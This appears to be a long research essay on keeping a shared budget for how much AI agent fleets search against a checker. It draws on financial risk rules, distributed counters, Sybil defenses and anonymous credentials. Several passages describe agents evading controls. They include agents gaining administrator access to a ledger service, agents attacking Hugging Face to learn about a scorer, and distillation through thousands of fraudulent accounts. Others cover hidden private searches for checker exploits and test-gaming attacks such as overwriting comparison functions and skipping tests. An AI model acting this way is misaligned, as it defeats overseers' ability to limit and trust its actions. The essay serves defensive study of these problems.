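The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), only the broker may adjust the controls during the day. A sister company that trades through the broker may not control them, and any outside supplier of the software must be independent of the customer. An equivalent rule for AI would deny control of the ledger to both the instances and the customer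 running them. OpenAI's package service would not have met that standard in July, because the agents gained administrator access to it.

The rule is weaker on the size of the limit. SEC staff say brokers choose the dollar amount using reasonable business judgment and should be ready to justify it. Brokers earn money from trading, so some may set the limit too high. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, lists unreasonable limits among the failings that FINRA finds in its oversight of US brokers. It also criticizes firms that let an exchange set their limits without their involvement.

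Each total also covers only one broker. A customer with five brokers can have five limits, and the credit rule does not require the brokers to combine them. When a broker's customer is itself a broker, the limit applies to that second broker, not to each of its clients. Similarly, an AI developer that sold access through resellers could enforce a limit on every reseller and still know little about the instances using that access.

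A count of searches could not include a discount like the one for unlikely orders, because each query has to count in full even if the instance then drops the plan.

### Adding up accounts under common control

Limits on futures trading come closer to capping a total across many actors. A futures contract fixes a price now for a later purchase or sale, and position limits cap how many such contracts one person may hold. To keep traders from avoiding the cap by opening more accounts, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on Positions* (2018) requires them to add up the positions in every account whose trading they control or in which they own at least 10 percent. People who trade under an agreement, even an unspoken one, count as a single person.

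Under the control test, a company would have one limit for all its AI instances, however many it launched. The agreement test is harder to apply, because when agents from different companies pool their discoveries without being told to, it isn't clear that any people have agreed to anything.

An owner with a stake of 10 percent or more need not add a company's positions to its own if the two trade independently. Neither may know the other's trading decisions. They must use separately developed trading systems, keep the people who control trading apart, and have procedures that block access to each other's trades, including separate physical locations. These conditions would make a good test of whether two groups of AI instances search independently. Two copies of the same model would fail it even if they never communicated, because they weren't developed separately.

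Another provision in the Code of Federal Regulations fits copied AI systems especially well. It requires anyone who controls several accounts with substantially identical trading strategies to add them together, even if an exemption would otherwise apply. In practice, regulators have largely suspended this requirement. CME Group's *Position Limits and Accountability Levels* (2025), a notice from a large exchange operator, says that Commodity Futures Trading Commission staff granted relief in 2019 and extended it in July 2025. The relief doesn't protect traders who willfully use such accounts to evade the limits. Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) adds that, unlike earlier extensions, this one lasts until a future rule takes effect.

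Exchanges can see a trader's total position across firms, which no single firm can see. Under the CME Group rules, firms that handle customers' contracts must send daily reports on large positions. A trader who exceeds a limit by spreading contracts across several firms loses the right to keep those positions confidential from those firms. The limits apply throughout the day, and exceeding one is a violation even if the trader didn't intend it. Some contracts instead have an "accountability level", which traders may exceed, but the exchange can then demand an explanation and order them to stop adding contracts or to reduce their holdings. A budget holder could use a similar early threshold for a fleet whose searches had started to grow unusually fast.

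Position limits are calculated differently from an optimization budget, however, because opposite positions cancel and searches don't. A trader who has bought 62,000 contracts and sold 1,000 has a net position of 61,000. Position limits also leave out unfilled orders, which are the equivalent of dropped plans.

The most important difference is that position limits apply to each person, not to the market as a whole, so two unrelated firms may each hold the maximum. The two battery companies would therefore have separate limits and no cap on their total, even if they ran the same AI model against the same world model.

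### A committee that set one total

The US Census Bureau adds random noise to its published statistics and sets a single privacy-loss budget for all of them combined. Its *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) makes the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee responsible for managing this loss for the 2020 census. The committee consists entirely of senior career executives, according to the Bureau's *New DAS Phase*, so the engineers who built the system did not set its limit.

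A larger budget gives more accurate statistics but less privacy. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) reports that, after more than 600 experimental runs, the committee chose a budget of 10.3 for data on people and 1.9 for data on housing. Four earlier demonstrations had used 4.0 and 0.5. In June 2021, the Census Bureau (2021) announced that the committee had set the final parameters for the redistricting data.

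If these budgets are read as the ε of ordinary differential privacy, one person's record could change the probability of any result by a factor of up to about 55 with a budget of 4.0, and up to about 30,000 with a budget of 10.3. These are worst-case limits, and typical privacy losses may be much smaller. The increase shows that a budget holder without a profit motive may still have a strong reason to loosen the budget when its users need accuracy. It doesn't show that the committee gave in to pressure, because the Census Bureau had expected the final budget to be well above the early ones.

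The committee had advantages that the holder of an optimization budget would lack. The bureau held the confidential data, and its own staff chose which statistics to publish. A checker's users would choose new queries after seeing earlier results, and might run copies of the checker elsewhere. The bureau could also calculate the privacy loss from each release, but nobody has a reliable formula for the harm from each search.

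### What AI laws count

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The model's provider must then assess and reduce such risks across the EU, including risks from the model's use. A provider could reasonably take this to include the combined effect of all the model's instances. But the Act doesn't require a provider to add up the instances' searches, or to combine its risk with a competitor's.

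Like the position-limit rules, California's SB 53 groups affiliates together. It adds their revenue to a developer's own when deciding whether the developer exceeds $500 million a year and so has extra duties. But the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Many smaller failures across a fleet could fall outside that definition even if their total harm were greater.

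New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate large developers individually. Neither law probably requires anyone to add up risk across competing companies, though only a close reading of both texts could rule that out.

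## Can the count be kept without a central authority?

The two battery companies could try to keep a common count themselves, without putting a regulator or the checker's operator in charge. They would have to agree on how much of the budget is left, know who is using it, and see every search that should count. Distributed computing has good methods for agreeing on a total, even when networks fail. Knowing who is using the budget is harder, because one party can open many accounts. A search on a private copy of the checker may also leave no record.

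### Splitting a budget between sites

*The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) describes how many users can draw on one number at the same time. An ordinary database locks a record while someone changes it, so everybody else has to wait. With escrow, the database sets aside only the amount a user asks for. If 1,000 units are in stock and unfinished orders have reserved 300, between 700 and 1,000 will remain once those orders are completed or cancelled. The database accepts a new order only if 700 units would cover it, so every accepted order can still go through, whatever happens to the others.

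O'Neil compares this to a company that puts the money for an overseas deal into a separate account. If a hurricane or a revolution cuts off communication with the people handling the deal, the company can keep spending the rest of its money.

Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, worked out when separate copies of a database can accept changes without contacting each other. Suppose the copies start from the same state, which satisfies some rule, and each accepts only changes that keep its own data within that rule. If merging the copies always gives a result that satisfies the rule, they can work independently. If merging can break the rule, they can't keep it while also answering every request and ending up in agreement, unless they coordinate first.

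A spending limit fails this test. Suppose the limit is 1,000, two copies both show 990 spent, and each accepts another 10. Each copy then shows a valid total of 1,000, but the merged total is 1,010.

Coordinating on every request is slow over long distances. Bailis and colleagues calculated that servers in Virginia and Oregon could agree on at most 12 conflicting changes a second, and servers in eight locations around the world on slightly more than two. At the slower rate, recording one round of 16 queries from each of 1,000 instances would take about two hours.

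*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) describes a bounded counter, which avoids most of this delay by dividing the limit among sites in advance. Each site can then use its share of the budget without contacting any other site.

Suppose ten sites each start with 100 units of a 1,000-unit budget. Together they have spent 520, including 20 at site 10, when site 10 loses contact with the others:

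| | Site 10 | The other nine sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Spent before the break | 20 | 500 | 520 |
| Most they can spend during the break | 80 | 400 | 480 |

Neither side knows what the other is doing, but together they can't spend more than 1,000. If each side had kept a copy of one common balance instead, both copies would have shown 480 units left. Each side could have spent all 480, bringing total spending to 1,480.

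The drawback of this safety is that units can be stranded at sites that don't need them. If site 10 has no more work, its 80 units stay unused while the other nine sites run out and start refusing requests. In the worst case, all ten sites lose contact at the start and only one has any work, which strands 900 units. Escrow gets around the result of Bailis and colleagues by sometimes refusing a request that the total budget could have covered, instead of coordinating.

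While the sites are in contact, they can move units to where the work is. Let Rᵢᵢ be the units that site i started with, Rⱼᵢ the units that site j has given to site i, and Uᵢ the units that site i has spent. Site i can then spend

$$R_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}R_{ji}-\sum_{j\ne i}R_{ij}-U_i.$$

A site that started with 100 units, received 40, gave away 10 and spent 60 has 70 left. Only the site itself can record what it spends or gives away, so its record of those amounts is always up to date. News of a gift from another site may arrive late, so a site's count of what it has left may be too low but never too high.

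In Balegas and colleagues' system, a site that is running low requests units from a site that has more, taking half the difference between them. For example, a site with 10 units would request 40 from a site with 90, leaving both with 50. The researchers tested this system, called a bounded counter, in three Amazon data centers, two in the United States and one in Europe, starting with 6,000 units. Clients never overspent with the bounded counter, while an ordinary counter without coordination let them overspend by more as the number of clients grew. Most requests were fast because they stayed within one data center, but there were occasional delays when a site had to fetch more units.

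### Why a silent site's units can't simply be taken back

The nine connected sites can't safely reclaim the 80 stranded units, because they can't distinguish a shutdown at site 10 from a lost connection. If they spend the 80 units and site 10 does too, the total reaches 1,080.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how AI agents could make the same mistake. An agent has permission to make two payments, so it lets workers A and B make one each. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. After a while, the software assumes that A has failed and returns A's permission to the pool, and B uses it to make another payment. Then A's original payment goes through. The agents have now made three payments with permission for two, although each step looked reasonable when it happened.

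Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep counting an action with an unknown outcome against the budget until there is reliable evidence that it did not happen. They don't treat a long wait as evidence, so if none arrives, that unit of budget is permanently lost. They also prove that no system can keep an unassigned unit available on both sides of a broken connection without the risk of spending it twice. Model checking and experiments with deliberate crashes support the design, but Zhu and Wang have not tested it in production.

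A search budget would need the same rule for lost replies. If an instance queries the checker and the connection fails, the answer may still arrive later, so the query has to count.

A looser system could let every site spend freely and add up the totals afterward. That would help investigators, but Mohammadi and Bindschaedler argue that a budget that agents can spend twice provides only information, not control.

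### When the sites don't trust each other

The bounded counter assumes that sites may crash but never send false reports. Competing companies would need stronger protection, since each could gain by underreporting how much of the budget it has used. Digital currencies face the same problem, because an owner may try to spend the same money twice.

Many cryptocurrencies rely on consensus, a procedure by which all participants agree on one order for every payment. Consensus is slow and difficult, and in a network with unpredictable delays, no deterministic method can guarantee it if even one participant may fail. In *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency (Extended Version)*, Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2019) prove that payments don't need consensus when each account has one owner. Only the owner can withdraw money, so the owner alone decides the order of withdrawals. The other participants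 just have to check that the balance covers each withdrawal.

An account with several owners does require consensus among them. Guerraoui and colleagues prove this by using a shared account to elect one of its owners. Suppose an account contains 6 units, and owners 1, 2 and 3 try to withdraw 5, 4 and 3 units respectively. Any two of these withdrawals total at least 7, so only one can succeed. The remaining balance is then 1, 2 or 3, which is the number of the successful owner. All three owners can read the balance and agree on the winner. Building such an account is therefore at least as hard as achieving consensus among its owners.

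When participants may lie, Guerraoui and colleagues replace consensus with a secure broadcast, which guarantees that all honest participants receive the same messages from an owner in the same order. The owner therefore can't tell some of them about one payment and others about a conflicting one. Each payment carries a sequence number and a list of the incoming payments that helped fund it. In an early test with up to 100 participants, the broadcast system handled 1.5 to 6 times as many payments as a consensus-based system.

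The battery companies could therefore each have an account and record every charge as a payment from it. They would need consensus only if both could draw directly on a common pool. Later work further reduces the need for consensus. *Stingray* (2025) presents a single-owner bounded counter that can be updated without consensus, and *CryptoConcurrency* (2022) describes shared accounts that use consensus only when the balance can't cover all the competing payments.

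These protocols tolerate only a limited number of dishonest participants. *CryptoConcurrency* needs 3f + 1 record keepers to withstand f dishonest ones, so a group of 100 can tolerate at most 33 dishonest ones. If one company secretly ran 34 of the 100, the guarantee would fail.

### One party with many names

In a Sybil attack, one participant runs many identities to gain influence. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked whether participants can prevent this without an authority to verify identities. In the paper's model, participants know each other only through messages, and every message arrives. Real networks are less reliable, so the attack should be at least as hard to prevent in practice.

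Participants can test a newcomer themselves. For example, they can set a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve but almost none to check. They can also accept newcomers that enough existing members vouch for. Douceur proves that both methods have serious weaknesses:

| How participants accept identities | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Each identity passes a resource test | With 1,000 times the minimum resources, present 1,000 identities |
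| The tests take place at different times | Present any number, reusing the same computer for each test |
| Members vouch for newcomers | With as many dishonest members as the required number of vouchers, create any number |
| Members test newcomers at different times before vouching | With 1,000 honest members and 50 vouchers required, present 20 identities using one minimal computer |

To avoid all four problems, participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test everyone else at the same time, and the required number of vouchers would have to exceed the number of dishonest or faulty members. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large system. They are especially unrealistic for AI because a company with a data center may have many thousands of times the computing power of a small user.

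A fixed budget could instead be divided in proportion to proven computing power. Splitting a data center into a thousand identities would then gain its owner nothing. But the tests of computing power would still have to run simultaneously, they would use computation that participants want for other work, and the largest company would receive the largest share of the budget.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows that a limit on each account can do little to restrict total use. The company accuses three Chinese AI developers of training models on answers from its model, Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or around 670 per account. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. According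 to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three had responded publicly when the article appeared.

The case shows that people will create tens of thousands of accounts when the answers are valuable enough. It doesn't show that usage limits alone led to so many, because the accounts also got around Anthropic's ban on commercial access from China. Anthropic found the campaigns partly through synchronized activity, shared payment methods and repeated prompts. It could compare these signs because it could see many accounts, whereas a group of separate sites would have to share their records to do the same.

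### Anonymous credentials and their issuers

The usual defense is to have a trusted body issue identities. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, only this approach could eliminate the attack completely. But Douceur doesn't explain how to ensure each party gets only one identity. The survey notes that in practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which may be expensive, and that the issuer must also cancel lost and stolen identities.

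Issued identities can let sites track everything a person or company does. Anonymous credentials reduce this problem. An issuer gives a user a cryptographic token, and a website can later confirm that the token is genuine without learning who received it. In October 2025, Cloudflare, a web security company, proposed using such credentials to limit AI agents' requests without identifying their users.

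Several draft internet standards describe how the count could be kept without a central authority. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun, 2026) specifies a credential that a client can use repeatedly up to a limit. In the IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026), a credential holds a number of credits. Spending some of them cancels the credential, and the user receives a new one for the rest.

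These credits could work like the units of a bounded counter. If issuers created exactly 16,000 credits and every query used one, no fleet could make more than 16,000 queries, however many names it used. The checker would still have to keep a list of canceled credentials. If ten sites each ran a copy of the checker without sharing that list, a user could use the same credit ten times. Making each credit valid at only one site would prevent this, but it would strand unused credits, as escrow does.

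Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) proposes a system with many issuers. A website where a user has a subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing could vouch for that user. Other sites would learn only that an issuer they trust had vouched for the user, not which one. An AI agent could use its owner's credentials, or the company running the agent could vouch for it.

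Mozilla's limits, like quotas tied to paying customers, depend on something an attacker can't easily copy. Making extra queries harder to get in this way may be enough to stop spam, but a global budget needs a fixed total. If a $5 subscription comes with 16 queries, a million queries would require 62,500 subscriptions and cost $312,500. That would deter most spammers, but not necessarily a power company that expects to gain millions from a better plan.

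The total also depends on the issuers' honesty. An issuer that secretly creates ten times as many credits as it should increases its part of the budget tenfold. If sites can't see which issuer a credit came from, they may notice that the fleet has spent too much without knowing which issuer caused it. Mozilla suggests combining encrypted reports to calculate a score for each issuer without revealing individual users. The design is still a sketch, and Mozilla says it needs a full privacy and security analysis.

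Anonymity also makes it harder to respond once an instance finds an exploit. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) allows per-agent limits but doesn't support auditing agents' behavior or blocking particular agents. The checker's operator could see that a dangerous plan had passed, but might be unable to trace the earlier queries that led to it or find the other instances that received it.

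According to sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), Cloudflare describes a trilemma in which a system can easily have any two of decentralization, anonymity and accountability, but not all three. Cloudflare hopes that anonymous credentials can provide all three. With a fixed budget, this would work only if the issuers were accountable for how many credits they created. A small group of known issuers could divide the total among themselves with a bounded counter, but the system would then depend on trusting several authorities instead of one.

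### Searches that never reach the ledger

Even a perfect ledger that identifies every participant correctly records only the queries submitted to it. Suppose a company has its own copy of the checker, and one plan in a million exploits an error in it. If the company tries a million plans on its own computers, it has a 63 percent chance of finding an exploit. It can then submit only that plan, and the ledger will record one query, just as it would for an honest company that submitted its first idea.

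The copy doesn't have to be exact. Suppose a company has built an imitation of the checker, and one in ten exploits that work on the imitation also work on the real one. The company would need to submit ten exploits on average to find one that works. If one in a million plans exploits the imitation, the company would have to search about ten million plans privately to find those ten, but the ledger would show only ten queries.

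Publishing a checker, or the weights of a neural network that serves as one, therefore makes it impossible to count queries reliably. Weights are the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, and anyone who downloads them can run the network without contacting its developer. A later version can fix known errors, but people can still use old copies to find any errors that remain in the new one. Publishing only the weights of the AI system that proposes plans does less damage, because users would still have to send those plans to a checker that someone else controls.

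The operator could keep the checker secret and let others use it only through a metered service. This prevents direct copying, but every answer reveals something about how the checker works. A standard result from learning theory gives a rough idea of how much. If the checker is one of H possible sets of rules, and an imitator finds a set that fits

$$m\ge\frac{\ln H+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

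randomly chosen answers, then with probability 1 − δ the imitation will disagree with the checker on at most a fraction ε of similar cases. For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of rules, about 70,000 answers would be enough for 99 percent agreement with 95 percent confidence. At 16 queries per account, that would take about 4,400 accounts, fewer than a fifth of the number in Anthropic's report.

One of the campaigns Anthropic describes collected Claude's judgments as well as its answers. Claude graded responses against set criteria, and so served as a reward model for training another system. Anthropic doesn't say how closely any resulting grader matched Claude.

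An imitation that agrees with the original system in 99 percent of cases may still not help someone looking for very rare errors. The 1 percent of cases where they disagree is 10,000 times as large as a one-in-a-million flaw, so the imitation could easily lack that flaw and have others of its own. Imitations are more useful for finding common errors, or errors that the two systems share because their developers used similar data. Finding a set of rules that fits all the answers may also take far too much computation.

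Secrecy also keeps outside experts from looking for mistakes in a world model, and companies may not want to rely on a grid model they can't inspect. It can make the checker a target, too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about a scorer whose workings they could only guess at.

Another option is to run copies of the checker only inside sealed hardware that counts queries. Mozilla objects to a similar method for websites, in which a device's manufacturer certifies what software the device is running. This gives the manufacturer control over which hardware and software people may use. The checker would likewise depend on whoever made the sealed hardware, so the count would still need a central authority.

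### Search inside a model

An AI system can also search without running a checker. It may consider a thousand plans while reasoning, predict which would pass and submit one. The operator can count the words the system writes while reasoning, but this doesn't show how many plans it considered, because a long text may compare many plans or work out one carefully. A neural network may also weigh some options in its internal calculations without writing them down.

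Measuring divergence could reveal this search in principle, because a plan that the system selected from a thousand should be unusual under the trusted distribution. In practice, the measurement is difficult. If r is a possible line of reasoning, the probability of submitting plan a is

$$Q(a)=\sum_r Q(r)\,Q(a\mid r),$$

and the sum covers every text the system might have written. The ledger sees only one of them. By the end of that text, the system may be almost certain to submit the plan, and so would a trusted model that had read the same text. Comparing the two at that point would give a divergence near zero, the same loophole that hides an exploit received in a message.

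Training can hide an even larger search. If a developer trains a model against the checker for millions of attempts, the model may learn an exploit and then propose it on its first try after deployment. A ledger that starts at deployment would record that one query and miss the millions before it. Queries made during training would therefore have to count too, including those made by other developers whose models or data the fleet later uses.

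### Controlling the choice instead of the search

A quantilizer could limit the effect of a hidden search without needing to detect it. Trusted software at the checker could draw possible actions from the trusted distribution, let the AI system rank them, and pick at random from the top tenth. The quantilizer's bound doesn't depend on how the system produced the ranking, so it would hold even if the system had spent a year searching a private copy for exploits.

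The ledger would then charge log(1/q) for each decision, which can be computed exactly because the ledger controls the choice. These charges are additive, so the sites could divide them like the units of a bounded counter.

This protection gives up most of what makes a powerful AI system useful, because the system can only choose among actions that the trusted distribution already produces, and a tight budget leaves it little choice even among those. That distribution must also be free of the exploit, and every action must go through the trusted software. Zhu and Wang's guarantees similarly require every action that draws on the budget to pass through a gateway that the agents can't bypass.

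### Where a count can work

The obstacles differ between arrangements:

| Arrangement | Can the parties agree on the total? | Do they know who is spending? | Can they see the search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs all the instances and the only checker | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but not search inside a model |
| Known companies use a metered checking service | Yes, with escrow | Yes, if someone verifies their ownership | Queries to the service, but not to imitations |
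| Anyone with a credential can use the service | Yes, if issuers keep to their quotas | Only as well as the issuers do | Queries to the service, but not to imitations |
| Anyone can download the checker | Only for the queries they report | No | No |

The battery companies fall into the last row because each runs its own copy of a public grid model. Escrow could allot each company 5,000 plans from a shared budget of 10,000, and secure broadcast could stop either from reporting different totals to different people. Neither method would reveal a company that tried 20,000 plans and reported 5,000. To make the count reliable, the companies would have to let outsiders inspect their computers or move the checking to a service that neither controls and that keeps its world model private.

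A budget for actions is easier to track than one for searches, because a power company can hide the plans it tries but can't easily hide a battery discharging into the grid. If a gateway controls every battery, operators could divide a limit on total discharge in advance and stay within it even if they lost contact with each other. That limit would cap the damage from any exploit that works by discharging too much power, no matter how much searching it took to find the exploit.

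## Is a shared budget worth its cost?

Limiting search rules out some good plans along with the harmful ones. If the acceptable amount of harm stays the same, the limit also has to tighten as the fleet grows, so a shared budget rules out the most good plans when there are the most instances to control.

### What a fixed tolerance leaves to a growing fleet

Suppose a fleet makes N decisions a year. Under trusted behavior, each decision causes a catastrophe with probability c, and people will accept an expected T catastrophes a year from the whole fleet. If every instance is a quantilizer with the same q and the harms are separate, the expected number of catastrophes is at most Nc/q. Keeping this within T requires

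$$q\;\ge\;\frac{Nc}{T}.$$

A million instances making 10,000 decisions a year each would make ten billion in total. If c is 10⁻¹² and T is 0.05, or one catastrophe every twenty years, q must be at least 0.2. The table covers other fleet sizes, and its last column assumes that scores follow a normal distribution.

| Decisions a year | Smallest permitted q | Average gain in score over trusted behavior |
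|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.1 | 1.75 standard deviations |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 1.40 |
| 20 billion | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| 50 billion | 1 | 0 |
| 100 billion | none | risk too high even without selection |

Doubling the fleet from ten billion decisions to 20 billion raises q to 0.4. A fleet five times the original size can only imitate, not optimize. The total gain from selection across all decisions peaks at 25 billion decisions, where q is 0.5, and adding more instances beyond that reduces it.

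This result depends mainly on keeping T fixed while N grows. If T rose in proportion to N, q would stay at 0.2. A proportional tolerance makes sense when AI systems take over decisions that people would otherwise have made at the same risk. It makes less sense when the decisions are new, or when society couldn't recover from the harm, since running more instances doesn't make anyone better able to survive it.

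The formula also gives a worst case, because it assumes that every harmful action ranks in the best fraction q. If harmful actions were spread evenly through the ranking, selection would add no risk, and the ten-billion-decision fleet would cause an expected 0.01 catastrophes a year at any q.

Lowering c would help as much as raising T, but c is hard to know. Confirming a rate of 10⁻¹² from experience would take about three trillion trusted decisions without a catastrophe, or 300 years of this fleet's work. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys open problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, and it questions where trusted distributions would come from. It also warns that as a quantilizer selects more strongly, its performance will seem to improve while the risk grows, until it fails, possibly suddenly.

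### DeepMind's objection

Researchers at Google DeepMind doubt that such limits are worthwhile even for a single agent. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they argue that satisficers (which take the first action that scores above a set threshold) and quantilizers restrict all of an agent's planning, which would reduce performance too much to justify the protection. *MONA* (2025) adds that it is hard to tell what level of performance is good enough.

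The DeepMind researchers don't measure this cost and acknowledge that most of the designs they discuss for limiting optimization are untested in frontier systems. In Carey's small experiments, quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation on only one of three tasks, which is consistent with the researchers' pessimism.

They are more hopeful about the training method that gives *MONA* its name. It rewards an agent for plans that an overseer approves of, but not for results beyond a short horizon. For example, an agent that writes tests and then code to pass them could learn to make the tests easy. Under this method, the agent is rewarded for writing tests that look useful to the overseer, so it gains nothing by preparing an exploit for later. This could make agents less likely to look for exploits that take several steps, but it doesn't limit how many candidates a fleet submits to a checker.

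### Limiting only high-stakes decisions

The best answer to DeepMind's objection is to limit only the decisions that could do serious harm. The same report suggests that agents could ask users for approval before consequential actions, such as finalizing an expensive purchase.

Some evidence suggests this would not affect most work. In the agent records that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined, only 22 percent of tool calls had an external effect, such as paying, deleting or sending something. In a simulation with both refundable and final transactions, charging only for unrecoverable losses let agents carry out 1.8 times as much work, measured by value, as a cap on face value did. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the transactions were more alike.

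Suppose all of the catastrophic risk in the ten-billion-decision fleet comes from 1 percent of its decisions. The other 9.9 billion need no limit on selection, which removes most of the performance loss. But the 100 million risky decisions carry the same total risk as before, so they still need a q of at least 0.2. A growing fleet benefits only if its high-stakes decisions increase more slowly than its other work. That seems plausible in some areas. For example, a country doesn't get more power grids when a company doubles its number of instances.

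Mislabeling decisions as routine could greatly increase the risk. Suppose 1 percent of the fleet's risk under trusted behavior comes from mislabeled decisions, and the instances choose the best of a thousand candidates for each. That could raise this part of the risk a thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 0.1 expected catastrophes a year, which is twice the whole tolerance. Routine decisions would therefore need a loose limit.

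Some harms arise without any high-stakes decision, as when thousands of household assistants overload the power network. An instance doing routine work may also discover an exploit that another instance then uses for something important. The ledger should therefore record every query to the checker, even if only high-stakes actions count against the budget.

### Repairing the checker

Developers could work on fixing the checker's errors instead of limiting search. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied checkers that were programs for scoring agents on benchmark tasks. They tested whether weaker AI models could repair these programs well enough for them to resist stronger models.

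The method first moves the checker into its own sandbox and sends it only the files an agent is supposed to produce. A weaker model then reads the checker's code and tries to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second copy of the model repairs the weakness. The system accepts a repair only if a reviewer finds that the task's requirements haven't changed, known honest solutions still pass, and a fresh agent can still solve the task. The attacker then tries again, for up to 15 rounds on one of the benchmarks, Terminal Bench.

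Afterward, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, attacked the original and repaired checkers. The table shows the percentage of its attempts that succeeded:

| Benchmark | Without the checker's code: before | After | With the checker's code: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | 69.9 | 12.1 | 99.3 | 63.1 |
| KernelBench | 93.1 | 0.0 | 98.1 | 81.1 |
| SETA | 90.1 | 35.1 | 98.9 | 74.2 |

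The repairs worked well against an attacker that couldn't see the code, but much less well against one that could. On Terminal Bench, when the weaker model had searched for exploits without seeing the code, Opus 5 with access to the code still broke the repaired checkers in 91.2 percent of attempts. A developer would do best to hide the code from the fleet and show it to the testers.

The repairs had little effect on honest work. Opus 5's success rate on the real Terminal Bench tasks fell from 93.1 to 91.2 percent. Without the three tests of each repair, it fell to 71.2 percent, so untested repairs can block a lot of useful work.

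For a fleet, the main weakness of this evidence is that Opus 5 had only three attempts at each task. Across the three benchmarks, it could initially exploit 295 tasks without seeing the code, and after the repairs it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. But three failures on a task rule out only a success rate above about 63 percent, with 95 percent confidence, and a fleet might make thousands of attempts.

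Opus 5 broke 17.6 percent of the repaired Terminal Bench tasks within three attempts. It would have broken about 32 percent if every task had the same 12.1 percent chance of being broken on each attempt. The lower figure is a hopeful sign, because it suggests that the remaining weaknesses are concentrated in fewer tasks.

### When a repair restores the budget

How much longer the fleet can safely search after an error is fixed depends on the errors that remain. Suppose one in a million candidate plans is an exploit. If a single error causes nearly all of these exploits, and other errors account for only one plan in a billion, fixing that error lets the fleet search about a thousand times as many plans before it can expect to find another exploit. If a thousand equally common errors cause the exploits, fixing one raises the expected search only from 1,000,000 plans to about 1,001,000.

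One task in the study, fixing a bug in the astronomy software Astropy, needed several repairs, and it seemed at first to have many errors because the attacker kept finding new ones. The attacker started by disabling the function that compared the program's results with the right answers. The repairing model wrote a new comparison function, and the attacker overwrote it. When the repairing model built the comparison directly into the tests, the attacker made up answers, skipped tests and ended the program early. After the last repair, Opus 5 failed in all three attempts, even though it could see the code. It succeeded in all three attempts against a version that had been repaired only once, using attacks collected in advance.

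Later rounds of repair helped less on Terminal Bench. The first two rounds reduced Opus 5's success rate with the code from 96.1 to 76.8 percent, while the last five reduced it only from 67.0 to 63.1 percent.

A budget holder could test a repaired checker before deciding how much budget to restore. If testers try n candidates and find no exploit, the true rate of exploits is probably below 3/n. To conclude that the fleet's chance of finding an exploit is probably below 1 percent, the testers would need to try about 300 times as many candidates as the fleet will. That is a lot of testing for a large fleet, and it works only if the testers search the same way the fleet does.

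*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to focus on the worst remaining error. In its model, an AI system scores each action and subtracts a penalty, which is a warning signal from an overseer multiplied by a caution setting λ. The system takes a known safe action unless another action still scores higher. If every harmful action triggers a warning of at least κ, and none beats the safe action by more than B before the penalty, then the system avoids all harm when

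$$\lambda=\frac{B}{\kappa}.$$

Doubling the weakest warning halves the caution required, but strengthening the warnings for other harmful actions does not change this bound. If a harmful action that scores above the safe one triggers no warning, no value of λ will prevent it.

Repair also works only if people survive the first failure. According to *MONA*, fixing bad behavior requires that people can identify and correct the problem, and replacing a model may take too long. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can predict the level of capability at which people will lose control of a system. Repair deals with known errors, while a budget could limit the AIs' search for errors that nobody has found yet.

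### Errors that every instance shares

Repair can't start until someone notices an error, and copies of the same model may all miss it. In *VERIHARNESS*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt each of a set of banking, law and consulting tasks ten times. When all ten attempts gave the same value, that value was wrong 34 percent of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right in 74 percent of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47 percent.

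Zhang and colleagues then used the same model as a reviewer, with access to the source documents. One copy settled disagreements among the ten attempts, and another looked for mistakes in the claims they all shared. The second copy never rejected a correct shared claim, but it missed many shared errors. In about 70 percent of those misses, it checked a correct intermediate result but overlooked a mistake in a later step. Using the review to choose the best attempt improved scores by 6.1 points where the answers differed, but by only 0.6 points where all ten agreed.

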